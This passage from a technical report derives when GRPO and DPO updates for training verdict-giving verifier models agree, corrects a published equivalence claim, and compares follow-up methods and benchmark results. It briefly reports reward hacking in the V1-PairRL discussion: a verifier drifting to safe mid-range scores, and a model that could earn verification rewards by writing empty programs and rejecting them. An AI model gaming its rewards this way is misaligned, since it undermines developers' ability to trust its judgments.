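If the answer should be rejected, the two verdicts swap places and the update is −(β/2) · ∇z. In both cases the update has the same direction as GRPO's.

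The result holds for pairs drawn from the current model, but for bare verdicts the source of a pair does not affect its gradient. Every pair of a right and a wrong verdict on the same answer contains the same two texts, whether the current model, an older model or a person wrote them. The source affects only how many pairs each answer contributes.

The requirement that the model equal the reference is more restrictive. In ordinary DPO, the two are equal only at the first step, and the logistic factor then starts to change. Resetting the reference to the current model before every step would keep the factor at 0.5.

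### The same direction with different weights

For a single answer, the difference between s and β/2 hardly matters, because changing the learning rate can compensate for it. At p = 0.8 and β = 0.1, GRPO's push is 0.4 and DPO's is 0.05, so DPO with eight times the learning rate would take the same step.

No single learning rate can make the GRPO and DPO updates match for many answers at once, because s varies between answers while β/2 is constant. Suppose a batch contains two correct answers, with p = 0.5 and p = 0.95. GRPO gives the first answer 2.3 times the weight of the second, while DPO with one pair per answer weights them equally. If the two answers' ∇z vectors are equally long and at right angles, the GRPO and DPO batch updates differ in direction by 21 degrees.

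With only two verdicts, any method that favours the right one must follow ∇z for a correct answer and −∇z for an incorrect one, so the agreement in direction on one answer is not specific to reinforcement learning and DPO. Imitating the right verdict, the method Sareen and colleagues used, also follows these directions. On a correct answer, its gradient is ∇ log p = (1 − p) · ∇z. The methods differ only in their weights, which the table compares for a correct answer, with each column scaled to equal 1 at p = 0.5.

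| p | GRPO, large group (s) | Plain policy gradient (p(1 − p)) | DPO at the start, one pair per answer (β/2) | Imitation (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Of the four methods, only imitation gives the most weight to answers the verifier gets wrong. The two RL methods give the most weight to answers it is unsure about, while DPO initially weights all answers equally, including those the verifier already judges reliably.

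The gradient also splits into a direction and a weight when models are trained to solve problems. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares GRPO with a leave-one-out method, which subtracts the average reward of the other outputs in the group from each output's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For 0/1 rewards, the two methods' gradients have the same direction on each prompt. If p is the probability of a reward of 1, GRPO weights the prompt by the square root of p(1 − p), and the leave-one-out method weights it by p(1 − p), up to a constant.

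### The general results behind the match

Several papers connect GRPO to preference learning, and the match for verdicts is a simple case of that connection. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (May 2025) describes GRPO with 0/1 rewards as a form of group preference optimisation. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ties GRPO to DPO most explicitly. It first appeared in October 2025 with the subtitle "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO".

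Wu and colleagues start from the same success-minus-failure form of GRPO as *Goldilocks RL*. They describe GRPO as contrasting N successes with M failures, where N and M vary with the sampled outcomes, and DPO as contrasting one success with one failure. They conclude that the two methods optimise the same underlying objective and differ mainly in where the outputs and preferences come from.

The proof supports only the weaker conclusion that GRPO and DPO are both contrastive losses. Wu and colleagues call a loss contrastive if its gradient raises the probabilities of positive outputs and lowers those of negative ones, with coefficients that depend on the loss. Many losses with quite different coefficients fit this definition, so two contrastive losses need not have equal, or even parallel, gradients.

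Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, state the connection more precisely for 0/1 rewards and updates without clipping. In a group of K outputs with m successes and n failures, they pair every success with every failure and take the difference between their log-probability gradients, success minus failure. The GRPO gradient is the average of these differences multiplied by √(mn)/K, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The DPO gradient is also a weighted sum of such differences, but each pair has its own weight, β times the logistic factor. Truong and colleagues therefore call the methods equivalent "up to positive weighting".

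DPO's gradient need not point in the same direction as GRPO's, although they also say that DPO preserves the direction. Both gradients are sums of the same pair differences with positive weights, but different weights can give different directions. If DPO has already learned one pair and not another, its weights might be 0.12 and 0.5, while GRPO still weights the two equally.

Two special cases do give exactly the same direction:

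- **Bare verdicts on one answer.** Every pair has the same difference, ∇z for a correct answer, so the cone shrinks to a single line of positive multiples. The weights can't turn the update, at any stage of training.
- **A model that equals its reference.** Every DPO weight is β/2, so DPO averaged over all the pairs in a group is a positive multiple of the GRPO gradient for that group. This holds for outputs of any length, including verdicts that follow written reasoning, as long as they share a prompt and both methods use whole-output log-probabilities.

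The last condition excludes some common versions of GRPO. The version that Wu and colleagues analyse divides each output's contribution by its length, whereas DPO sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens. Dividing by length has no effect when both verdicts are one token long, but it does when outputs vary in length.

Experiments by Truong and colleagues show how far two methods can differ in practice despite this kind of equivalence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to plan and use tools over several turns. DPO on whole attempts scored 30.0% on the AIME24 competition problems, while a GRPO method for the same kind of system scored 40.0%. On 2Wiki, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the scores were 61.5% and 77.2%. A fuller version of their method, which also compared intermediate steps and gave more weight to hard pairs, beat GRPO on both, with 50.0%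 and 81.5%. The comparison isn't a clean test of the theorem, because they used one pair per group and chose it partly by how few steps and tool calls each attempt needed. But the theorem establishes equivalence only up to positive weighting, which leaves choices of this kind open.

### Groups of two

GRPO most closely resembles DPO when it samples only two outputs per prompt. A group then contributes only if one output succeeds and the other fails. The mean reward and the standard deviation are then both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Vojnovic and Yun pointed out in February 2025 that the advantages in such a group depend only on the order of the two rewards, not their size, as in a preference comparison.

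These advantages use a standard deviation calculated with a divisor of N, the number of samples. Some implementations divide by N − 1, which makes the standard deviation larger by a factor of √(N/(N − 1)), as *SPPO* (2026) notes. In a group of two, the advantages then shrink to about +0.71 and −0.71. In a group of 16, they shrink by only about 3%.

For two bare verdicts on a correct answer, the expected update takes three steps:

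1. The verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p).
2. When they differ, the update is the average of the two terms, ½ · (∇ log p − ∇ log(1 − p)), which is ½ · ∇z.
3. Multiplying the two gives p(1 − p) · ∇z.

This is ∇p, the plain policy gradient. Dividing by the standard deviation no longer affects the weights, because every group that contributes has the same standard deviation, 0.5. Wu and colleagues reach the same conclusion through the advantages. A success gets +1 only if its partner fails, which happens with probability 1 − p, so its average advantage is 1 − p. A failure gets −1 only if its partner succeeds, so its average is −p. These averages are the rewards minus their mean, without division by s.

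Smaller groups therefore give relatively more weight to uncertain answers. A correct answer with p = 0.5 gets 2.3 times the weight of one with p = 0.95 in large groups, 3.9 times in groups of eight and 5.3 times in groups of two.

Groups of two also remove the mismatch in weights between GRPO and DPO. Suppose a developer samples two verdicts per answer from the current model and forms a DPO pair only when they differ. An answer then yields a pair with probability 2p(1 − p), and each pair contributes (β/2) · ∇z while the model equals its reference. The expected update per answer is

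2p(1 − p) · (β/2) · ∇z = β · p(1 − p) · ∇z

which is β times the two-sample GRPO update for every value of p. For an answer to be rejected, both updates change sign. With this way of collecting pairs, the first DPO step and the first GRPO step agree across a whole batch of answers, apart from the constant β. The weights in the table above differ because DPO there gets exactly one pair per answer, however rarely the model would produce one.

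Wu and colleagues tested groups of two on models that solve mathematics problems, not on verifiers. They trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with either 2 or 16 sampled solutions per problem, going through the training problems ten times in both cases, and tested them on five benchmarks. Training with 2 solutions kept 98.1% of the average performance reached with 16, using 12.5% of the sampled solutions and 21% of the training time.

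The individual results behind the average favour different group sizes. After training on one set of problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.8% on AMC 2023 with groups of two and 69.7% with groups of 16. After training on another set, it scored 64.6% with groups of two and 61.8% with groups of 16. Wu and colleagues kept 512 solutions in every batch by using eight times as many problems per batch for the two-sample version, and they also raised its learning rate eightfold. The result therefore shows that small groups can work well with these adjustments, but it does not show that group size alone makes no difference.

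Wu and colleagues attribute GRPO's success to the contrast between right and wrong outputs rather than to accurate estimates of the mean reward. They argue that subtracting the failures' gradient from the successes' cancels noise common to both. This explanation barely applies to bare verdicts, because all successes on one answer have the same gradient, as do all failures, so neither side has noise to cancel.

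The savings may not carry over to verifiers either. A verifier that is right 95% of the time gives the same verdict twice in 90.5% of groups of two, and those groups contribute no gradient. Wu and colleagues note a similar loss of data when a model already solves most of its training problems, and suggest sampling again whenever a group is unanimous. A bare verdict also takes only a few tokens, far fewer than a long solution, so sampling fewer verdicts matters mainly for verifiers that write out their reasoning.

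## The gradient for a correct and a rejected answer, and when it matches DPO

When a verifier trains on a correct answer and a rejected answer together, GRPO adds the updates for the two. It raises the log-odds of "correct" for the correct answer and lowers them for the rejected one. From the single-answer results in the previous section, the sum is

**∇J = s+ · ∇z+ − s- · ∇z-**

where s+ and s- are the reward spreads for the correct and the rejected answer. Pan and colleagues argue that this sum has the form of a DPO gradient. It does if the two spreads are equal and the DPO loss compares log-odds. Pan and colleagues compare log-probabilities instead, and that gives a different direction for any verifier that can tell the two answers apart.

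### The argument for equivalence

Pan and colleagues consider one correct answer and one rejected answer to the same question. Their derivation has five steps:

1. The verifier writes the same number of verdicts on each answer, so the two gradients count equally.
2. The gradient for the correct answer is 2s+ · ∇ log p+.
3. The gradient for the rejected answer is 2s- · ∇ log(1 − p-), which they replace with −2s- · ∇ log p-.
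4. They assume matched proficiency, meaning that the verifier accepts the correct answer about as often as it rejects the incorrect one, or p+ ≈ 1 − p-. The two spreads are then about equal, and a single s can stand for both.
5. The total is 2s · (∇ log p+ − ∇ log p-).

Pan and colleagues read this total as a DPO gradient by treating the verdict "correct" on the correct answer as the preferred output, and the same verdict on the rejected answer as the dispreferred output. For the cable question, the preferred output is calling the $34 solution correct, and the dispreferred output is calling the $42 solution correct. They describe the two gradients as mathematically equivalent in structure and conclude that balanced training implicitly builds preference pairs.

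### Log-probabilities give the wrong balance

Steps 2 and 3 treat ∇ log(1 − p) and −∇ log p as equal, although they are equal only at p = 0.5. The correction below is this report's own derivation.

Let p+ = 0.8 and p- = 0.2, which satisfies the assumption in step 4 exactly and makes both spreads 0.4. The GRPO gradient for the correct answer is then

0.4 · ∇ log p+ − 0.4 · ∇ log(1 − p+)

At p+ = 0.8, ∇ log(1 − p+) equals −4 · ∇ log p+. The total for the correct answer is therefore (0.4 + 1.6) · ∇ log p+, or 2 · ∇ log p+.

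For the rejected answer, the gradient is

0.4 · ∇ log(1 − p-) − 0.4 · ∇ log p-

At p- = 0.2, ∇ log(1 − p-) = −0.25 · ∇ log p-, so the total is −0.5 · ∇ log p-. The exact coefficients are 2 and −0.5, while the formula in step 5 gives 0.8 and −0.8.

The exact result looks lopsided only because log-probabilities are an awkward scale for it. When p+ is already 0.8, log p+ can't rise much further, and its gradient is short: ∇ log p+ = 0.2 · ∇z+. The gradient of log p- is longer, 0.8 · ∇z-. In log-odds, the exact update is therefore an even contrast:

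2 · 0.2 · ∇z+ − 0.5 · 0.8 · ∇z- = 0.4 · ∇z+ − 0.4 · ∇z-

Converting the formula in step 5 in the same way gives 0.16 · ∇z+ − 0.64 · ∇z-, which puts four times as much weight on the rejected answer as on the correct one. Under matched proficiency, this ratio is always p+/(1 − p+), the odds that the verifier is right. Pan and colleagues report that verification accuracy rose from around 55% to over 85% during training. If the verifier were equally accurate on both kinds of answer, the ratio would rise from 1.2 to 5.7, so their approximation would be good at the start and poor by the end.

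The table compares the coefficients for several verifiers. The first number in each cell is for the correct answer and the second is for the rejected one. The last column uses 2s+ and −2s-, the values before Pan and colleagues assume equal spreads.

| p+ | p- | Exact, on log-odds | Exact, on log-probabilities | Pan and colleagues, on log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50, −0.50 | 1.00, −1.00 | 1.00, −1.00 |
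| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40, −0.40 | 2.00, −0.50 | 0.80, −0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.22, −0.22 | 4.36, −0.23 | 0.44, −0.44 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40, −0.40 | 2.00, −2.00 | 0.80, −0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.22, −0.50 | 4.36, −1.00 | 0.44, −1.00 |

Under matched proficiency, the wrong direction comes entirely from the last replacement in step 3. Without it, the sum would be 2s · (∇ log p+ + ∇ log(1 − p-)), which at p+ = 0.8 and p- = 0.2 equals 0.16 · ∇z+ − 0.16 · ∇z-. This is shorter than the exact update but points in the same direction, so it raises the probability of the right verdict on each answer. Pan and colleagues need the last replacement so that both terms refer to the verdict "correct", as in an answer pair.

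The difference matters most for features the two answers share. Suppose the verifier's only adjustable parameter raises or lowers the log-odds of "correct" by the same amount for every answer. Both ∇z+ and ∇z- then equal 1. At p+ = 0.8 and p- = 0.2, the exact GRPO update is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so the parameter doesn't change. The formula in step 5 gives 0.16 − 0.64 = −0.48, which would lower the probability of "correct" for every answer.

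This error doesn't affect CoVerRL's training, because GRPO computes its gradient from the sampled verdicts, not the simplified formula. But a developer who took the equivalence literally and replaced GRPO with a DPO loss on the log-probability of "correct" would add a gradient term that pushes the verifier towards rejection.

### When the spreads are equal

Matched proficiency guarantees equal spreads, but it isn't the only way to get them. The spreads are equal when p+(1 − p+) = p-(1 − p-), which rearranges to

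(p+ − p-) · (1 − p+ − p-) = 0

The two spreads are equal when p- = 1 − p+, which is matched proficiency, or when p- = p+. In the second case, the verifier accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often and can't tell them apart. Equal spreads are therefore no evidence that a verifier works. At p+ = p- = 0.8, for example, such a verifier is right on only half of a balanced set, yet both spreads are 0.4 and GRPO gives an even contrast.

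The formula in step 5 has the right direction in general only for a useless verifier like this one. The exact coefficients on the log-probabilities are sqrt(p+/(1 − p+)) and −sqrt(p-/(1 − p-)), which have equal size only if p+ = p-, meaning the verifier does not distinguish the answers.

If neither equality holds, even the log-odds of the two answers are weighted unequally. At p+ = 0.95 and p- = 0.5, the rejected answer gets 2.3 times the weight of the correct one. Pan and colleagues regard such an imbalance as a useful curriculum, but it departs from the DPO form.

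Smaller mismatches matter little when both probabilities are near 0.5, because the spread changes slowly there. In the earlier example of a CoVerRL batch, where the rejected answer was $44, the rarest one, instead of $42, the spreads were 0.43 and 0.48. If ∇z+ and ∇z- are equally long and at right angles, the update is only about 3 degrees from an even contrast.

Two features of the actual algorithm disturb the balance even when the average acceptance rates match. The first is that it pools different solutions on the correct side. Suppose again that the verifier accepts four clear solutions with probability 0.95 and four terse ones with probability 0.5, so the average is 0.725. A rejected answer with p- = 0.275 has the same spread, 0.45. But each correct solution has weight p(1 − p) divided by the pooled spread, and these weights average 0.33, so the correct side gets about three quarters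 of the weight of the rejected side. This happens because differences between solutions raise the pooled spread without adding to any one solution's gradient.

The other is the small size of the groups. A small group changes only the length of a bare-verdict update on a single answer, but with two answers the lengths vary independently, so the direction of the combined update varies too. With eight verdicts on each answer, p+ = 0.8 and p- = 0.2, there is a 28% chance that exactly one of the two groups is unanimous. The update then directly changes the log-odds of only one answer and does not contrast the two. Under matched proficiency, the two answers' updates still balance on average, because small groups reduce the expected length of both by the same share.

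### The same verdict under two prompts

Another problem with equating this training with DPO is that DPO compares two different outputs for one prompt. Here the output is the same, "correct", and the prompts differ because each contains the answer to be judged. The contrast results in *MulFeRL* and *When Right Meets Wrong* don't solve this problem, because for a verifier they apply to each answer separately.

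Different prompts matter because Z, the normalising sum in the DPO derivation, generally doesn't cancel between them. Write x+ for the prompt with the correct answer and x- for the prompt with the rejected answer. The difference between the rewards for the verdict "correct" is

r(x+, "correct") − r(x-, "correct") = β log(p+ / p+_ref) − β log(p- / p-_ref) + β (log Z+ − log Z-)

The standard DPO loss omits the last term.

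Ordinary preference data can't supply the missing term either, because it only compares outputs for the same prompt, and those comparisons don't determine how outputs for different prompts compare. Rafailov and colleagues define two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every output for one prompt changes neither the preferences between those outputs nor the best policy, but it can reverse comparisons with outputs for other prompts.

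Training on single outputs with rewards, instead of pairs, raises the same difficulty. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) notes that the Z term then does not cancel, so the method has to learn it explicitly.

*Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) instead collects preferences across prompts directly, rather than inferring them from comparisons within each prompt. People compare one prompt and its response with another prompt and its response, and the model learns from these preferences. If the two prompts are the same, the procedure reduces to the ordinary one.

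For bare verdicts, another original calculation shows when the extra term vanishes. With a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one,

Z = a · e^(1/β) + (1 − a)

where a is the reference model's probability of the right verdict. This probability is p+_ref for the correct answer and 1 − p-_ref for the rejected one. Z is therefore the same for both answers exactly when the reference model has matched proficiency. At p+_ref = 0.8 and p-_ref = 0.2, with β = 1, both values are 2.37 and the extra term disappears, even though the prompts differ.

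If the reference model instead accepts both answers with probability 0.8, Z is 2.37 for the correct answer and 1.34 for the rejected one, leaving an extra term of 0.57. At the start of training, when the model equals its reference, the direction of the log-probability form is right if p+ = p-, and Z cancels if p+ = 1 − p-. Both conditions hold only when p+ = p- = 0.5, which means the verifier is guessing.

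The missing Z term is the less serious problem for the gradient of a single pair. Omitting it changes the pair's weight but not the direction in which DPO pushes that pair, because Z depends on the reference model and the reward, not on the parameters being trained. In the example with p+ = p- = 0.8 and β = 1, the weight at the start of training would be logistic(−0.57) = 0.36 with the term and 0.5 without it. Across a batch, however, the omitted terms differ from pair to pair, which changes the relative weights and can change the direction of the combined update.

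The same problem arises in training vision-language models, which answer questions about images. To make such a model attend to the image, some methods keep a response fixed and contrast the image it describes with one it doesn't. The image corresponds to the answer being judged, and the fixed response corresponds to the verdict "correct". Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, point out that Z doesn't cancel in this setting. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, describe the leftover term as an offset that shifts the decision boundary arbitrarily for each training example. Both groups redesign the comparison so that the two outputs share a prompt, and both redesigns have a counterpart for verifiers.

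### DPO losses that do match

Z cancels within each log-odds, because "correct" and "wrong" are two outputs for the same prompt. In the notation of the DPO derivation,

β (z+ − z+_ref) = r(x+, "correct") − r(x+, "wrong")

and the same holds for the rejected answer. This suggests a loss on the difference between the two log-odds:

L = −log logistic( β(z+ − z+_ref) − β(z- − z-_ref) )

Its update is β times a logistic weight times (∇z+ − ∇z-). While the model equals its reference, the weight is 0.5, so

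**−∇L = (β/2) · (∇z+ − ∇z-)**

With equal spreads, the GRPO update is s · (∇z+ − ∇z-). The two have the same direction and differ only in length, as they did for a single answer.

The log-odds loss is also a genuine DPO loss, not just one with a similar shape. Imagine a prompt that contains both the $34 solution and the $42 solution, and let the output be two verdicts, which the verifier gives independently. The preferred output labels the $34 solution "correct" and the $42 solution "wrong", and the dispreferred output has the labels the other way round. Because the verdicts are independent, their log-probabilities add:

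- preferred output: log p+ + log(1 − p-)
- dispreferred output: log(1 − p+) + log p-

The difference is z+ − z-. Subtracting the same quantity for the reference model and applying the standard DPO loss gives the log-odds loss above. Both outputs have the same combined prompt, so Z cancels however proficient the verifier is. Pan and colleagues' claim therefore holds in a corrected form. With equal spreads, GRPO on a correct and a rejected answer initially follows the direction of DPO on two opposite labellings of the pair.

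The log-odds loss only measures how far apart the two answers are. Raising both log-odds by the same amount leaves it unchanged, so it can't correct a verifier that ranks the answers properly but accepts both. A developer who needs reliable verdicts, as opposed to reliable rankings, can add up two separate verdict-pair losses instead:

L = −log logistic( β(z+ − z+_ref) ) − log logistic( −β(z- − z-_ref) )

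This corresponds to the remedy that Liu and colleagues propose for images. They take two similar images and use the preferred response for each as the dispreferred response for the other. Training computes a separate loss for each image by comparing the two responses, then adds the two losses. For the verifier, the initial update is again (β/2) · (∇z+ − ∇z-). Later, each answer has its own weight, so if the verifier already judges the correct answer well, training can concentrate on the rejected one.

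Liu and colleagues also penalise any difference in size between the two preference margins. Translated to verdicts, their penalty is the square of

(z+ − z+_ref) + (z- − z-_ref)

which is zero if the two log-odds move equally far in opposite directions. It would discourage a verifier from drifting towards accepting or rejecting everything. This translation is an inference from the formula, and Liu and colleagues tested the penalty on image responses, not on verdicts.

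Deng and colleagues put both images into one prompt, in random order, and tell the model which one to respond to, so the two responses share a prompt. For a verifier, the prompt would contain both answers and an instruction to judge the first or the second. However, the model learns from prompts with two images but is later given only one. Deng and colleagues therefore also train on single images, and use the two-image preference as a target for the single-image preference whenever the two-image preference is correct and more confident.

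Both groups report better overall results than earlier methods on five benchmarks. Those results don't isolate the Z term's practical effect, because Liu and colleagues also add their margin penalty and build new response pairs, while Deng and colleagues also add the two-image target and use edited images as harder negatives.

### Both answers in one prompt

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents V1-PairRL, a method that trains a single model to write programs and to judge them. The verifier's prompt contains a problem and two of the model's own solutions, and the model gives each solution a score from 1 to 10. The training program rescales these scores to between 0 and 1. Test cases determine whether each solution is correct.

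The shared prompt removes the obstacle posed by Z, but the training still isn't DPO, because the reward doesn't depend on which solution the model prefers. Each score earns credit only if it is within 0.2 of the truth, where the truth is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. The credit is 1 minus the error, and the reward is the average over the two solutions. For a correct and an incorrect solution, some possible scores give:

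| Score for the correct solution | Score for the incorrect solution | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.00 |

All three rows rank the solutions correctly, so all three would count as successes under a pure preference loss. Singh and colleagues added the threshold because the verifier otherwise learned to give every solution a safe score near the middle.

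Their choice of pairs also differs from DPO's. They train on pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution, but also on pairs of two correct solutions, where neither is preferable. They exclude pairs of two incorrect solutions because the model writes the solutions it later judges, so it could get easy verification rewards by writing empty programs and rejecting them.

The formula with s doesn't apply to V1-PairRL, because its rewards aren't limited to 0 and 1 and it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also samples verdicts on several different prompts, rather than several verdicts on one prompt, and subtracts the mean reward across those prompts. A pairwise verifier that only had to name the correct solution, "first" or "second", would match DPO more closely. It would have one prompt with two possible outputs, so the single-answer derivation would apply unchanged, and GRPO and DPO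 would both raise the log-odds of naming the correct solution.

Singh and colleagues compared the pairwise method V1-PairRL with V1-PointRL, an otherwise similar method that gives the verifier one solution at a time and the same kind of reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with each method and had it choose among 16 of its own programs. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench-v5, V1-PairRL reached 53.9% and V1-PointRL 47.4%. V1-PairRL also led by 6.8 points on LiveCodeBench-v6 and by 7.3 points on CodeContests.

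Much of this advantage may come from seeing both solutions at test time rather than from the training. Before this training, the same base model already scored 4.3 points higher on LiveCodeBench-v5 and 6.7 points higher on CodeContests when it judged pairs instead of single solutions. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a common scale for solutions judged alone, a problem similar to comparing rewards across prompts. In one of their examples, a verifier that saw one solution at a time gave the maximum score to 12 of 16 programs and selected one that was too slow to pass. Pairwise judging selected a faster program that passed.

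### Conditions for the match

The table applies to bare verdicts on one correct and one rejected answer, except where it mentions a batch. The match is between the GRPO update and the DPO loss on log-odds.

| Condition | What it secures | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers receive the same number of verdicts | The two terms of the GRPO sum count equally | The answer with more verdicts gets more weight |
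| p- = 1 − p+ or p- = p+ | Equal spreads, so GRPO contrasts the two log-odds evenly | The answer with the larger spread gets more weight, 2.3 times as much at p+ = 0.95 and p- = 0.5 |
| All verdicts on the correct side judge the same solution | One gradient, ∇z+, with weight s+ | Pooling lowers the total weight of the correct side if some solutions are easier to accept than others |
| The groups are large | Each update has the expected balance | A unanimous group contributes nothing, so some updates move only one answer's log-odds directly |
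| The DPO loss compares log-odds, not log-probabilities of "correct" | The same direction as GRPO when the spreads are equal | The rejected answer gets too much weight if p+ > p-, four times that of the correct answer at 0.8 and 0.2 |
| The outputs that DPO compares share a prompt | Z cancels | Each pair has an unknown offset, which changes its weight in the batch |
| The model equals its reference | Every DPO pair has weight β/2 | Pairs the model has already learned lose weight, and with separate verdict-pair losses the balance within a pair can change too |
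| GRPO makes one update per round of sampling | Clipping has no effect | Clipping can remove some verdicts from the gradient and upset the balance between the answers |
| All pairs in a batch have the same spread s | GRPO and DPO agree on the direction of the whole batch update | GRPO gives more weight to pairs the verifier is unsure about, while DPO initially weights all pairs equally |

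## Where the two methods part as training proceeds

GRPO and DPO can take the same first step and still produce different verifiers, because the matches derived above hold only while the model equals its reference. After the first update, the size of GRPO's update on an answer depends on the verifier's current probability p, while DPO's depends on how far training has moved the log-odds from their starting point. Over a long run, this difference affects how fast the verifier learns, whether it gets verdicts right or only rankings, how confident it ends up, and how much wrong labels harm it.

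### How quickly the verifier becomes confident

Suppose a verifier gives bare verdicts and initially accepts a particular correct answer only 1% of the time. Every method considered here multiplies ∇z by a weight that changes as p rises. The table gives the actual weights, whereas the earlier table scaled them to 1 at p = 0.5. Imitation means ordinary supervised training on the right verdict with cross-entropy loss. The DPO row uses one verdict pair, β = 0.1 and a reference model with p = 0.01.

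The last two columns come from an original calculation that treats z as the only adjustable parameter and takes very small steps. The first gives the share of steps from p = 0.01 to p = 0.99 that occur while p is below 0.5. The second compares the number of steps needed to reach p = 0.999 with the number needed to reach 0.99.

| Method | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.99 | Share of steps below p = 0.5 | Steps to 0.999 relative to 0.99 |
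|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 1 − p | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 5% | 9.3 times |
| Plain policy gradient, p(1 − p) | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.010 | 50% | 5.2 times |
| GRPO, sqrt(p(1 − p)) | 0.099 | 0.500 | 0.099 | 50% | 2.1 times |
| DPO, β · logistic(−β(z − z_ref)) | 0.050 | 0.039 | 0.029 | 43% | 1.4 times |

Imitation corrects a bad verdict quickly and then almost stops, while DPO slows down much less. DPO's weight falls by less than half over the whole range because, with β = 0.1, a change of 9.2 in the log-odds changes the input to the logistic function by only 0.92.

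GRPO lies between these extremes. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) solve its equation of motion for a model with one good and one bad output. With clean rewards and learning rate η, the probability of the bad output eventually falls as 4/(η²t²), where t is the number of steps, so doubling the training time cuts it to a quarter. By the same calculation, it falls only as 1/t under imitation or the plain policy gradient.

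GRPO's smooth weight at p = 0.01 is also an average over very uneven groups. With eight verdicts per group, 92% of groups contain no right verdict and give no gradient. Rad and colleagues point out that training never makes progress if p is exactly 0. Imitation and DPO avoid this problem when the right verdict comes from the label, since a developer can write "correct" into the training data even if the model never produces it.

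*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* argues that the choice of weight need not matter in the end. Like GRPO's arcsine function, the functions behind the other weights increase with the success probability. For imitation, the function is the logarithm. A version of GRPO that divided by the variance instead of the standard deviation would approximately maximise the log-odds. A model flexible enough to fit every prompt therefore maximises all these functions at a success probability of 1. The paper compares the choice to that between logistic and hinge loss in classification, where the better loss depends on the task.

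That argument breaks down for answers the verifier can't tell apart. Suppose a group of solutions look alike to it, and 70% of them are correct. It must accept all of them with the same probability p. An original calculation gives the p at which each method stops, with no penalty for leaving the reference model:

- Imitation balances 0.7 · (1 − p) against 0.3 · p and stops at p = 0.7.
- The plain policy gradient and GRPO each use the same weight for correct and incorrect answers at a given p. The net push is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times that weight, which is always positive, so p rises towards 1.

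Imitation therefore yields a probability p that a developer can read as the chance that an answer is correct. The two RL methods yield a verifier that always gives the more likely verdict, which earns the most reward but makes p a poor measure of how doubtful an answer is.

### Weights for an answer pair

For a correct and a rejected answer, the DPO loss on log-odds from the previous section gives both answers the same weight, which shrinks as the margin between them grows. GRPO weights each answer by its own spread, without comparing the two. The cases below take β = 1 and a reference model with log-odds of 0 on both answers, and leave out the common factor β.

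| z+ | z- | Acceptance rates | DPO weight on each answer | GRPO weights, correct and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 88% and 12% | 0.018 | 0.32 and 0.32 |
| 5 | 1 | 99% and 73% | 0.018 | 0.08 and 0.44 |
| 4 | 4 | 98% and 98% | 0.500 | 0.13 and 0.13 |

DPO treats the first two verifiers alike because each has a margin of 4, even though the second accepts the rejected answer 73% of the time. GRPO gives the second verifier a large update on the rejected answer and a small one on the correct answer. The third verifier doesn't separate the two answers, so DPO gives the pair the same weight as at the start of training. GRPO makes only a small update there because the verifier already puts nearly all its probability on one verdict for each answer.

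*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* criticises GRPO for not accounting for these margins when training models to solve mathematics problems. GRPO gives all correct solutions in a group one coefficient and all incorrect ones another. A correct solution with a large margin therefore gets the same weight as one with a small margin, and an incorrect solution gets no extra penalty for being likely.

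The paper's alternative, ConSPO, scores each solution by its average log-probability per token and passes the scores through a softmax. A correct solution then gets a larger update if the incorrect ones score nearly as high, and the highest-scoring incorrect solutions get the largest penalties. With one correct and one incorrect solution, the update's weight is a logistic function of the gap between their scores, much like the weight in DPO without a reference model.

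On seven mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 44.4% after ConSPO training and 40.0% after GRPO. Replacing only ConSPO's softmax with a plain difference in scores lowered its average to 42.7%, the largest drop from removing any one component.

The settings suggest another explanation for part of that drop. ConSPO divides scores by a temperature of 10 before the softmax, so gaps between incorrect solutions can't matter much. A solution whose log-probability per token is 0.5 higher than another's gets only 5% more weight. But the softmax also changes how much each question counts. In a group of eight solutions with nearly equal scores, the total weight on the correct ones is about 0.50 when one solution is wrong and 0.88 when seven are wrong. Under GRPO, it is 0.33 in both cases. ConSPO's advantage may come partly from giving harder questions more weight.

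For bare verdicts, a group has only one gap, the log-odds. As shown earlier, GRPO's weight doesn't depend on the sign of this gap, so GRPO can't give priority to an answer that the verifier usually misjudges.

### The right order with the wrong verdict

Suppose training leaves the correct $34 solution to the cable question with log-odds of 5 and the wrong $42 solution with log-odds of 3. The verifier ranks them in the right order, but it accepts the correct solution 99% of the time and the wrong one 95% of the time. On equal numbers of such correct and wrong solutions, only 52% of its verdicts would be right.

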